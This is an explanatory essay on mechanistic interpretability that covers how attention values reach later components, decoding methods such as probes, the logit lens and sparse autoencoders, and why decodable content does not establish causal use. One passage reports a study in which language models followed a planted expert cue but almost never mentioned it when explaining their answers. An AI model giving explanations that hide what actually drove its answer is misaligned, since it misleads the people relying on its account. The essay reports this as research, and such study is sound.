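# Tracing how a transformer uses an attention value: decoding, weight overlap and ablation

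## Attention values and the components that can read them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a transformer, components called attention heads move information from one place in a text to another. Researchers have several ways to find out what information a head has moved. Finding out what the rest of the network does with it is harder, because the head adds its output to a running total that every later component takes as input, and only some of those components respond to it.

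Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out a way to describe this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied toy models with at most two layers, so their findings about particular heads are now of historical interest. But their algebra is still in use, with nearly the same equations appearing in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

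### The residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has a set of attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each head and MLP takes the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

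Since every component only adds, the stream at any depth is a plain sum:

stream at token t = embedding of t + outputs of all earlier attention heads at t + outputs of all earlier MLPs at t

Components add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so what a head adds stays available to every later layer unless another component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such erasing in some MLP neurons, whose output weights pointed almost opposite to their input weights and would therefore remove whatever activated them.

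The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to sets of directions that don't overlap, and a later component can respond to only one of the heads.

Layer normalisation complicates this a little. Before a component reads the stream, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. All of these steps except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so when other components have added a lot, one head's contribution is scaled down more. The same head output can therefore have a larger effect in one text than in another.

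### From a value to a head output

Take one head and one source token s. The head multiplies the stream at s by its value matrix:

v_s = W_V x_s

Here x_s is the residual stream at s and v_s is the value vector, or value for short. The head also computes a key there, k_s = W_K x_s. When the model reaches a later token t, the head computes a query, q_t = W_Q x_t, and takes its dot product with every key up to and including t. A function called the softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to one. The weight a_ts is how strongly t attends to s. The head then mixes the values by these weights, multiplies the mixture by its output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at t:

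head output at t = W_O Σ_s a_ts v_s

An attention value belongs to one source token and has the head's small dimension. The head's output is at the destination token, mixes values from many tokens, and has the full width of the residual stream. Later layers receive a value only as part of a head's output.

A value can also carry information about tokens other than its own, because by the middle of the network x_s contains whatever earlier heads have moved to position s. For example, the value at a full stop may carry information about the sentence before it.

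During generation, the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that to produce the next token, a head needs the query of only the current token but the keys and values of all the tokens so far. Storing them avoids recomputing them for each new token. In an ordinary language model, tokens attend only backwards, so later text never changes a stored value, and the model has to compute its values for a story before it reaches the question about the story. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this order encourages models to learn to store information that might be useful later. If so, many stored values should go unused on any particular question.

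In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen use, several heads share the same keys and values (Go and Park, 2026, *PeekKV*). Each head still has its own queries and its own part of W_O, so one value can contribute to several heads' outputs, with a different weight and in a different direction for each. DeepSeek-V3 goes further by caching one compressed vector per token and rebuilding the keys and values from it.

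Two products of these matrices are used often. The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, maps the residual stream at the source token to what the head would add at the destination. The QK matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, maps the residual streams at two tokens to their attention score (leaving aside scaling and the treatment of position), and so determines which tokens the head attends to.

With the OV matrix the head output becomes

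head output at t = Σ_s a_ts W_OV x_s

and if one holds the attention weights fixed, each term in the sum depends on a single source token. Token s contributed exactly a_ts W_OV x_s, and the shares add up to the whole with nothing left over. The outputs of different heads add up in the same exact way. Elhage and colleagues pushed this further with a thought experiment: run an attention-only model once, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. The final scores are then a linear function of the input tokens (leaving layer normalisation aside). MLPs break this, since their neurons are not linear.

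Holding the weights fixed is a real condition, though. The weights sum to one, so if somebody deletes a token from the cache, all the others grow. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the third token the other two weights become 0.625 and 0.375. Go and Park derive the resulting change in the head's mixture o = Σ_s a_ts v_s when token j goes:

change in o = a_tj / (1 − a_tj) × (o − v_j)

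In the example, deleting v_3 changes the head's output by 0.25 × (o − v_3). Subtracting only the third token's share would change it by −0.2 × v_3. If v_3 equals the mixture o, deleting it changes nothing, even though it had a fifth of the weight. A value's share and the effect of deleting it can therefore differ within a single head, before any later component reads the output.

### Where a stored value can drop out

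A value can go unused because no later token attends to it. This seems to happen to most cached values on many tasks. Go and Park let Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct process a prompt, looked at where its heads attended at the first meaningful token of the answer, and then discarded all but 1.5% of the cache. The model kept 95.9% of its score on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. But on one of their tool-calling tests, accuracy fell from 67% to 40% even with a fifth of the cache left. They also chose which values to keep separately for each input, so a different question about the same document might have needed other values.

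A large attention weight does not show that a head is moving much information. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads often have a resting position, such as the first token of the text, to which they attend when nothing matches. The value vectors there are small, so the head moves almost nothing. To account for this, Elhage and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector before plotting it.

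A value can also have no effect after the head has attended to the token and added its output to the residual stream. A later component's input matrix may map the output's direction close to zero, or another component may have cancelled it. The output may also push an MLP neuron too weakly to activate it, or raise an attention score too little to redirect any attention.

Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, make a similar distinction. They criticize the usual benchmarks for not separating whether information is still in the cache, whether attention can reach it, and whether the model uses it in its answer. When they deleted around 90% of the cache in several Llama and Qwen models, false answers rose sharply, and so did the share of answer-bearing tokens deleted from every head.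 They also describe failures where those tokens were still in the cache, which they attribute to too many heads concentrating on the same tokens. That explanation is an interpretation of attention patterns, and the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence about deletion.

### The kinds of reader

A reader is any later component that takes the residual stream as input. "Reading" here means only multiplying the stream by a matrix. There are five kinds of reader, and a head's output at token t has a different kind of effect through each.

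| Reader of the stream at t | What changes |
|---|---|
| Query input of a later head | Where that head looks from t |
| Key input of a later head | Whether tokens from t onwards attend to t |
| Value input of a later head | What those tokens receive when they attend to t |
| MLP | Which neurons switch on, and so what the MLP computes and adds at t |
| Unembedding | Which next token the model predicts at t |

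Queries, MLPs and the unembedding act at position t. A head's output at t also contributes to the keys and values that later layers compute at t, which go into the cache and may have their effect hundreds of tokens later. Checking only the prediction at t will miss this later effect.

Where the reader is another attention head, Elhage and colleagues speak of composition. In Q-composition, a later head's query matrix reads the earlier head's output. In K-composition its key matrix does, and in V-composition its value matrix. (Composition scores, which researchers compute from the weights alone, estimate how strongly two heads connect in each of these ways.)

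Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern, while V-composition changes only the information that head moves. In V-composition, one head carries information from token r to token s, and a later head carries it from s to t. The pair behaves like a single head whose OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back would together fetch information from two tokens back.

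One head's output can feed a later head's queries, keys and values to very different degrees. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) built a model with two layers and one head in each. Given two names, one of them repeated, the model had to answer with the name that was not repeated. He then subtracted the first layer's output from one input of the second head at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% when he did this to the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. The model had only six names and an eight-dimensional stream, so these proportions can't be generalized to a large model. They do show why it is too coarse to ask only whether a later head reads an output.

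### Content, use and the induction head

The content of a value or head output is the information some decoder can recover from it. Its use is its effect on later components and the model's behaviour.

The standard example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, much later, "Ada" again, and each name is one token. After the second "Ada", the model should predict "Lovelace".

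In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Lovelace" attends to "Ada", takes the value there, and adds a vector to the residual stream at "Lovelace" that encodes "the previous token was Ada". In a later layer, an induction head computes its key at "Lovelace" from that stream, so the key includes this information. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches keys that encode "the previous token was Ada", so the head attends to "Lovelace". The head's OV matrix copies the identity of that token to the current position, where the unembedding turns it into a higher score for "Lovelace".

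The previous-token head writes information about "Ada" into the residual stream at "Lovelace". A decoder could correctly identify "Ada" there, but this wouldn't show how the model uses the information. The induction head uses it in a key to find the position to copy from, rather than to predict "Ada". This is called K-composition. The induction head's own output contains information about "Lovelace", which the unembedding reads directly.

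Elhage and colleagues found this pair of heads in their two-layer models, and the induction heads worked even on repeated strings of random tokens. The evidence for larger models was thinner at first, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it primarily behavioural. Interventions have since added to it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the output of all induction heads to zero brought models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters down to chance on made-up token sequences, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it presumably had another way to do part of the task.

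Whether a head uses an earlier head's output in its query, its key or both can depend on the kind of model. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides. A blank has no visible token to build a query from, so an earlier head has to supply the neighbouring token to the query as well as the key. The induction heads in these models therefore rely on both Q-composition and K-composition.

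Prakash and colleagues found a related arrangement in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which they gave short stories about two characters filling containers with drinks. The model places a reference to each drink's order of appearance beside the drink, where later heads read it through their keys, and at the end of the question, where they read it through their queries. When the two match, the heads retrieve the drink's name. In one test, the answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for a second story. When the researchers copied the stream at the final token from the second run into the first, at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the drink in the original story at the position the copied reference pointed to.

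## Decoding what a value contains

A decoder takes a vector from inside a model and returns something a person can check, such as a label or a list of words. Researchers apply decoders to single values, to head outputs, and to the residual stream after the heads have added to it. The main kinds are probes trained to predict one property, projection onto the model's vocabulary, and dictionaries of features learned from large numbers of activations. All of them can miss content that is in the vector or detect content that the model never uses.

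### Trained probes

A linear probe can test whether a head's values at the names of cities encode the country each city is in. A researcher collects the values for a few thousand cities, labels each with its country, and fits a linear map that predicts the label from the value. She then tests the map on cities she left out. This method requires her to name the property in advance and to assume that weighted sums of the value's entries are enough to recover it.

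A probe with enough parameters and training data may score highly by learning the task from the labels, using little from the model beyond the identity of each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this. It gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because a language model wouldn't be expected to encode random labels, the probe's accuracy on them measures how much it can learn by itself. The gap between this accuracy and the accuracy on the real task is more informative than either number alone. The small neural-network probes popular at the time often had a narrow gap, while linear probes had a wider one. The language models in those tests are now obsolete, but newer studies still use versions of the control, for instance by shuffling the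 labels.

A low score is hard to interpret too. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey how networks store more features than they have dimensions, and they work through a small example. Two features are each either on (1) or off (0), and the network stores both in a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

A decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero reads the first feature correctly except when both features are on and cancel. If each feature is independently on 5% of the time, this decoder explains about 95% of the first feature's variance. The best linear probe explains only half of it, however rare the features are. An MLP neuron could apply the same cutoff, so the feature could be available to the model even though a linear probe reads it badly.

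### Projection onto the vocabulary

Every language model already contains one decoder, the unembedding. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied it to the residual stream at earlier layers and called the method the logit lens. It needs no training and no labels. As *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes it, one multiplies any residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix and sorts the scores to find the closest tokens. For a single value, the projection is

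scores = W_U norm(W_O v_s)

where norm is the model's final layer normalisation and W_U is the unembedding.

Most implementations join the mixtures of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. A single head can still be projected separately because, as *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) explains, the matrix can be cut into one block per head. Multiplying each head's mixture by its own block and adding the results gives the layer's output.

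Decoding a value without W_O gives worse results. *VISIT* (2023) compared the 50 highest-scoring tokens for the heads with those for other parts of the model, both with and without W_O. With W_O, the heads' tokens aligned with the model's outputs and immediate predictions. This suggests that values are in a separate space until W_O maps them into the space the rest of the model shares. These results come from older models, but the formula still depends on this mapping.

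The normalisation divides the value by its length, so the projection discards that length. The tiny value at a head's resting position therefore produces a word list that looks as definite as the list for a large value.

The method also assumes that a direction represents the same thing in the middle of the network as it does at the unembedding. This is doubtful for outputs used mainly by other heads. In the induction example, a later head's key matrix reads the previous-token head's output, which need not resemble the vector that makes the model predict "Ada". The projection might return an unreadable list even when a probe would recover the name easily.

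A newer version, the Jacobian lens, partly corrects for this. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gives its formula:

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ), with J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and J_ℓ estimates how a small change there would alter the final stream. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because J_ℓ is an average, it can be wrong for a particular text. Like the logit lens, this method finds only content that corresponds to a token in the vocabulary.

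The choice of summary statistic can also hide an effect. Mazaheri's main measure was a word's percentile rank in a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, where first and twenty-fifth place differ by only 0.0001. The effect of the most important layers nearly disappeared on this measure because scores were already close to the maximum. A logarithmic rank showed the effect clearly.

One can also project in the other direction, from the vocabulary to the head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects each token's unembedding vector onto the subspace spanned by a head's weights and lists the tokens whose vectors keep the most length. The list shows which tokens a head is suited to reading or writing, but not which of them a particular value carried, because the calculation uses no input text.

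### Dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder looks for content without a list of properties or words to start from. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active parts:

z = σ(U h + b), ĥ = D z + c

The input is the activation h, and z is a much longer list of numbers, called latents, which training pushes to be mostly zero. Each column of D is a direction, and the rebuilt activation ĥ is the sum of the directions whose latents are active. U, b and c are also learned, and σ is a function that sets weak signals to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent is active and try to describe what those texts have in common.

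*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained such dictionaries on the concatenated mixtures of all the heads in a layer, so that a single latent could represent a feature spread over several heads. The step before σ is linear, so one can divide a latent's input exactly into a contribution from each head. Each head's mixture is a weighted sum of values, so one can divide its contribution further among the values at individual source tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) encoded each head's output separately and kept only the index of the most active latent as its code. This makes heads easy to compare but ignores anything else they moved.

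Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A latent with a convincing description is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The method also assumes that each feature is a single direction, that few features are active at once, and that the feature is complete at the layer in question. When these assumptions fail, the autoencoder still returns a reconstruction, but it may split one feature among several latents, or a specific latent may activate in place of a general one. For example, a latent for words starting with L could fail to activate at "Lovelace" because another latent already covers that name, so its inactivity does not show that the content is missing.

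Ordinary training also favours dictionaries that reconstruct whatever varies most, whether or not the variation affects the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 case study in which a standard sparse autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. A version trained to preserve the model's later activations and its output used two. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along that direction with one from another text, at tokens after the first, the output barely changed.

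*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a similar idea to the weights. It decomposes the value and output matrices into simple labelled pieces and ranks them by how well they align with each head. For one head, the best-aligned value pieces respond to punctuation, symbols and formatting, and the best-aligned output pieces are labelled "first token of the sequence" and "code, markup, and technical formatting". These labels describe when a piece is active, not what the rest of the network does with its output.

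### Values whose content is known by design

All of these decoders are fallible, so it helps to have a model in which nobody needs one. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, built such a model and called the design Bank of Values. In the last third of the layers, they removed the value matrix and gave each layer a table with one row for each of the 32,768 tokens in the vocabulary:

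value at position p = γ E[i_p]

Here i_p is the identity of the token at p, E is the layer's table, and γ is one learned number per layer. The rows of E are ordinary parameters learned in training. The value for "bank" is the same after "river" as after "savings", and unlike a value in an ordinary model, it cannot hold a summary of the preceding sentence. Queries and keys still come from the residual stream, so context determines where the heads attend.

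He and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters (12 layers) and 780 million (24 layers). The tables lowered the loss at both sizes, by about 1%. For the larger model, the loss fell from 0.722 to 0.714 bits per byte of text after about 8 billion training tokens, and from 0.671 to 0.663 after 100 billion. In the smaller model, a close variant that computes each value from the token's embedding alone lowered the loss from 0.854 to 0.845. With 100 billion tokens, the larger model improved on 16 of 21 benchmarks, but its score on a set of law-school admission puzzles fell from 0.300 to 0.187.

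Another version of the small model could mix the context-free value and the ordinary one in any proportion. Training pushed the weight on the ordinary value towards zero in several deep layers, while the weight on the context-free value grew past 10 in the last layer. The same substitution was harmful elsewhere in the network, and the loss rose from 0.722 to 0.741 when He and colleagues copied the first layer's values into every later layer of the larger model.

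In *Memory Attention*, Kang (2026) found that replacing the values with table entries alone lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 41.11% to 40.34% and made the model worse at predicting text on both of Kang's measures. The best average accuracy, 41.38%, came from adding the table entry to the token's key, which depends on context. The parameter counts imply that Kang replaced the values in all 24 layers. This would explain the apparent conflict with He et al., who also found that going beyond the deep layers was harmful. Earlier layers seem to need values that carry context, while the last few can do without them. Neither result shows that the deep values of an ordinary model are free of context, because these models learned from the start to work with tables.

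In the deep layers of a Bank of Values model, a value contains only the identity of one token, but its effect is still unknown. Once W_O has mapped it into the residual stream, the row for "coffee" might raise the score of "coffee", lower it to prevent a repetition, or activate MLP neurons related to drinks. He and colleagues also found that sharing one table among all the deep layers raised the loss, though they did not determine the mechanism. A shared table identifies the token just as well as separate tables do, so the form in which each layer stores the identity must matter. A decoder that returns "coffee" for every layer would miss this difference.

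### Content without use

Earlier studies found evidence that models leave readable information unused. In 2021 Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property from a model's activations until no linear probe can find it, then measures how much worse the model's predictions become. In BERT, a 2018 language model, how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing the property worsened predictions. A 2023 study that Shi and colleagues discuss found single neurons that detect French text. Deleting one raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

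A recent experiment shows the gap more starkly, although in a network without standard attention. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, trained small recurrent networks of about 78,000 parameters to remember pairs of tokens scattered among noise. Given the first token of a pair again, the network had to produce the second. Such a network keeps no separate list of values. Each head adds every key and value into one matrix and later reads the matrix with a query (leaving out some scaling):

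C_t = Σ_u w_tu k_u v_uᵀ, output = q_tᵀ C_t

The weights w_tu control how much of each pair the memory keeps. Many of the networks never learned the task. To see what their memories held, Aquino-Michaels multiplied the memory matrix by the stored key of a pair, fitted a linear map from the result to the correct answer, and tested the map on new sequences. As a control, Aquino-Michaels repeated the procedure with the key of a different pair from the same sequence. Some of the networks had a modified read, which makes the matrix closer to orthogonal before multiplying it by the query.

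| Networks | Accuracy on the task | Answer decoded, right key | Answer decoded, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, ordinary read (13) | about 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| Failed, modified read (7) | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| Solved, ordinary read (3) | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| Solved, modified read (9) | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

The failed networks held about half of the answers in a form that a linear map could read, but they could retrieve hardly any of them. The wrong-key figures show that the decoder's accuracy did not come from general features of the sequence. However, the decoder had a large advantage over the network, because Aquino-Michaels gave it the right key, while the network has to produce a query that matches.

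Aquino-Michaels concludes that these networks had failed to learn to read their memory. That seems the natural explanation, but a direct test was inconclusive. Replacing the query with the stored key inside the running network reduced even the successful networks from 93–97% to 19–40%, so the test could not show whether a better query would have helped the others. The networks are also tiny, and the task is artificial.

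Mazaheri found a similar gap in a large language model, Qwen3.6-27B, which uses standard attention in every fourth layer. Each prompt contained a table matching languages to symbols and a short passage in one of 20 languages. The final instruction might ask for the passage's language, the symbol matched to that language, or only whether the passage contained a question mark. A single linear probe, fitted to all the conditions together, decoded the language from the residual stream at the end of the prompt in every condition. Its accuracy was 57.5% when the model did not need the language and 80.8% when the model had to name it. With shuffled labels, it was 9%.

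Every prompt included the table of symbols so that the presence of the language's name didn't vary between conditions. When Mazaheri deliberately let it vary, the measured effect of the instruction on the lens readout grew by 26%, simply because the name appeared in some prompts and not in others.

In a further test, Mazaheri took activations from a run on a passage in a second language and copied them into the original run at layer 39. One version copied the whole residual stream at the end of the prompt, another only the attention layer's output, and a third only one head's contribution to that output. All three raised the second language's name in the Jacobian lens's ranking by a similar factor, roughly 40 to 70, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Copying the stream switched the model to the second language's symbol in 29 of 80 cases, copying the attention output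 did so in one, and copying the single head's contribution never did.

As expected, replacing the whole stream had a larger effect than replacing one part of it. But judging by the lens readings alone, the three interventions would have seemed about equally important. Within each kind of intervention, a larger shift in the readings went with a slightly larger effect on the answer (correlations of 0.08 to 0.27), so the readings were informative but a very poor measure of the effect's size. This comparison comes from one model and one family of tasks.

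Some readable content may not come from training. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Hänni and colleagues about single-layer MLPs with suitable random weights. If the inputs are many on-off features, few of which are on at a time, then for every pair a linear map can read from the neurons whether both are on. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of neurons. A probe for "the text is in French and mentions money" could therefore succeed on an untrained network, provided the two separate facts are in its input. Running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights would expose this. Random labels would not, because the probe does read the property from the activations. If the trained model gives a clearly better score than the random copy, training has made the property easier to read, though a later component may still not use it.

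## What a claim of use has to establish

A decoder can show what a value contains, but a claim about how the model uses the value is about a different part of the network, so a better decoder would not establish it.

A claim about content concerns the vector at one place in the model and one decoder. It holds if there is a decoder g such that

g(v(x)) ≈ Z(x) for most texts x in some collection

Here v(x) is the value or head output on the text x, and Z(x) is a property of the text, such as the country a city is in. This statement does not include any of the components after the vector.

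A claim about use concerns those later components. It compares how the model behaves on a text with how it would have behaved had the vector been different:

behaviour(x, v) ≠ behaviour(x, v′)

Both sides use the same text and weights. The replacement v′ might be zero, an average, or the vector from another text. Whether the two sides differ depends on every component that reads the vector, the texts tested, and the choice of v′.

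Suppose somebody copies a trained model and changes only the later components, so that every reader's input matrix maps whatever the head writes to zero. Both models compute exactly the same head output, so any possible decoder scores the same on both. But in the copy, leaving layer normalisation aside, that output has no effect on anything. Evidence that the output contains some information therefore can't entail that the model uses it.

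We can show that a model uses a value by finding just one component that reads the value and through which it changes the model's behaviour. To claim that the value is unused, or that it serves only one purpose, we have to check every component that reads it.

### Counting the readers

There are a lot of them even in a small model. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is long obsolete, but researchers still try out methods on it, as Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, does. It has 12 layers of 12 heads. Number the layers from 0 and take one head in layer 4. Its output at a token goes directly to:

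- the query, key and value inputs of every head in layers 5 to 11, which makes 7 × 12 × 3 = 252
- the MLPs in layers 4 to 11, which makes 8, since each layer's MLP runs after its attention heads
- the unembedding

That makes 261 direct readers. Each MLP counts as one here, although it contains thousands of neurons with their own input weights.

The head's output can also affect the prediction indirectly, by changing what a later head or MLP adds to the stream, which in turn changes the input to the components after it. In each of the seven later attention layers, a route can pass through one of 36 head inputs or skip the layer, and it can pass through or skip each of the eight MLPs. This gives 37⁷ × 2⁸, or about 24 trillion, routes from one head to the unembedding, without distinguishing between token positions. Most of them presumably contribute almost nothing on any given text, but the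 count doesn't show which ones matter.

### A small example

Suppose the residual stream has four dimensions and a head writes (1.8, 0, 0, 0) to it. Another component has set the fourth coordinate to 1, so the stream is (1.8, 0, 0, 1). A decoder that reads the first coordinate recovers the head's output perfectly. Four later units also read the stream.

Unit A has input weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and fires when its input exceeds 3. Its weights point in the direction that the head writes, so the cosine similarity between the two is 1, the highest possible. But its input is 1.8, so it doesn't fire.

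Unit B has input weights (0.2, 0, 0, 1) and a threshold of 1.2. The cosine between its weights and the head's output is only about 0.2. Its input is 0.2 × 1.8 + 1 = 1.36, so it fires. The head supplies about a quarter of that input, but without the head the input would be 1.0 and the unit would not fire.

The head's effect depends on what else is in the stream, even when the weights and the head's output stay the same. If the fourth coordinate were below 0.84, unit B would stay off even with the head's contribution, and if it were above 1.2, unit B would fire without that contribution. Unit A would also start to matter if another component added 1.3 to the first coordinate.

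Units C1 and C2 both read the first coordinate in full. C1 adds 1.8 to the score of some next token, and C2 subtracts 1.8 from it. Cutting off C1 lowers the score by 1.8, and cutting off C2 raises it by 1.8. Removing the head's output stops both contributions, so the score doesn't change. An experimenter who tests C1 alone would conclude that the head matters to the prediction, while one who removes the head's output would find no effect.

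Both would have measured correctly. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this kind of result with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. In the same way, the token's score depends on C1 and C1 depends on the head, but the score doesn't depend on the head. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks because many parallel paths connect any two components, but infers this from the architecture and doesn't measure how often it happens.

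### Five claims that go by the name of use

When someone writes that a model "uses" a head's output, they may mean that a reader could receive it, that a reader does receive it, that the reader changes as a result, that the model's behaviour depends on it, or that they know its specific role. The units in the example differ in which of these claims are true of them.

| Claim | Unit A | Unit B | Units C1 and C2 |
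|---|---|---|---|
| Could receive the output, given its input weights | Yes | Yes, weakly | Yes |
| Does receive it on this text | Yes, 1.8 | Yes, 0.36 | Yes, 1.8 each |
| Changes because of it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Makes the prediction depend on it | No | Only if a later component responds to B | Not together, as they cancel |
| Has a known role | No | No | No |

The last row is the same throughout because the numbers don't determine what the first coordinate stands for, or what the units do on other texts. In the other rows, a claim lower in the table requires the ones above it. If the prediction depends on a head's output, some reader must have changed, and it can only have changed if it received the output. But a claim higher in the table doesn't imply the ones below it, as units A, C1 and C2 show.

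A change in a reader can be worth knowing about even when it makes no difference to the prediction. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a very small language model, looked for the features behind its ability to continue numbered lists. It found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into it, because the search kept only components that affected the final answer. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target and found a chain of features, from detectors of single numbers in the first layer to detectors of increasing sequences in the third.

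Huang uses a ladder of causal claims with five rungs: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The first two don't involve any later component. An intervention effect means that behaviour depends on the component, and Huang's own ablations of GPT-2 small go no further than this. The ladder has no separate rungs for whether a later component could receive an output, does receive it or changes because of it, since Huang removes whole heads and looks only at the model's answers. It does distinguish an intervention effect from a specific causal contribution, because removing a component may affect a task only by disrupting the model in general.

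Shi and colleagues have a similar six-level scale for claims about features. At one level, researchers replace an activation with a decoder's reconstruction of it and check that the model behaves as before. This shows that the reconstruction kept whatever mattered, but not that any particular part of it mattered. In the example, replacing the head's output with zero would leave unit A's behavior unchanged. At the top level, an explanation has to predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to build it, which is a good test of whether someone knows a value's specific role.

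In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list inferring "the model computes with it" from "a probe can decode it" among the field's common gaps between claims and evidence. For instance, a probe might predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request because an earlier layer encodes something else that affects both that layer and the refusal. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods could establish. That result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some writers may use out of habit without intending a causal claim.

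### An effect that was mostly not specific

Even when the decoding is excellent, an effect may not be specific. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions that opened with a sentence attributing a wrong option to a domain expert. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models had to explain their answers, they almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still depended on which option the cue had named.

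In the most promising case, a direction in one model's activations recovered the cue's identity with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Editing the activations along that direction also had a clear effect, larger than the effect of editing along a random direction with matching geometry. Many studies would have stopped at these two results, but Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure with the cue labels scrambled. Editing along this direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue had named.

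The measure that Eftekharizadeh proposes is a subtraction:

specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of a matched intervention without the property's identity

The matching is never perfect. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the two interventions had changed its activations by different amounts, so the result may have another explanation. The failures are also limited evidence. These interventions at these places did not establish a dependence on the cue, but the cue could have acted through another part of the model or through a nonlinear code. Eftekharizadeh therefore reports the dependence as "not established" rather than absent.

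### Content depends on the decoder

One could object that the argument treats content as a plain fact about a vector when it is nothing of the kind. Whether a feature counts as readable can depend on the decoder, as with the two features stored in a single number. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds a more basic difficulty. The usual measure of how much an activation h reveals about a property Z is their mutual information,

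I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

that is, the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. This measure covers a range of inputs. A single fixed vector never varies, so its mutual information with anything is zero. To say what one particular value contains, a researcher therefore needs a decoder that she has fitted to many others.

This is correct, so a claim about content should name its decoder and its texts. But we still can't infer use from content, because the copied model with altered readers gives the same result whatever the decoder is. Researchers can make decoding more informative by choosing decoders that resemble the readers, such as linear maps for attention heads and maps with a cutoff for MLP neurons. If such a decoder succeeds, a reader of that kind could pick up the property, but this doesn't establish whether any of the 261 readers does.

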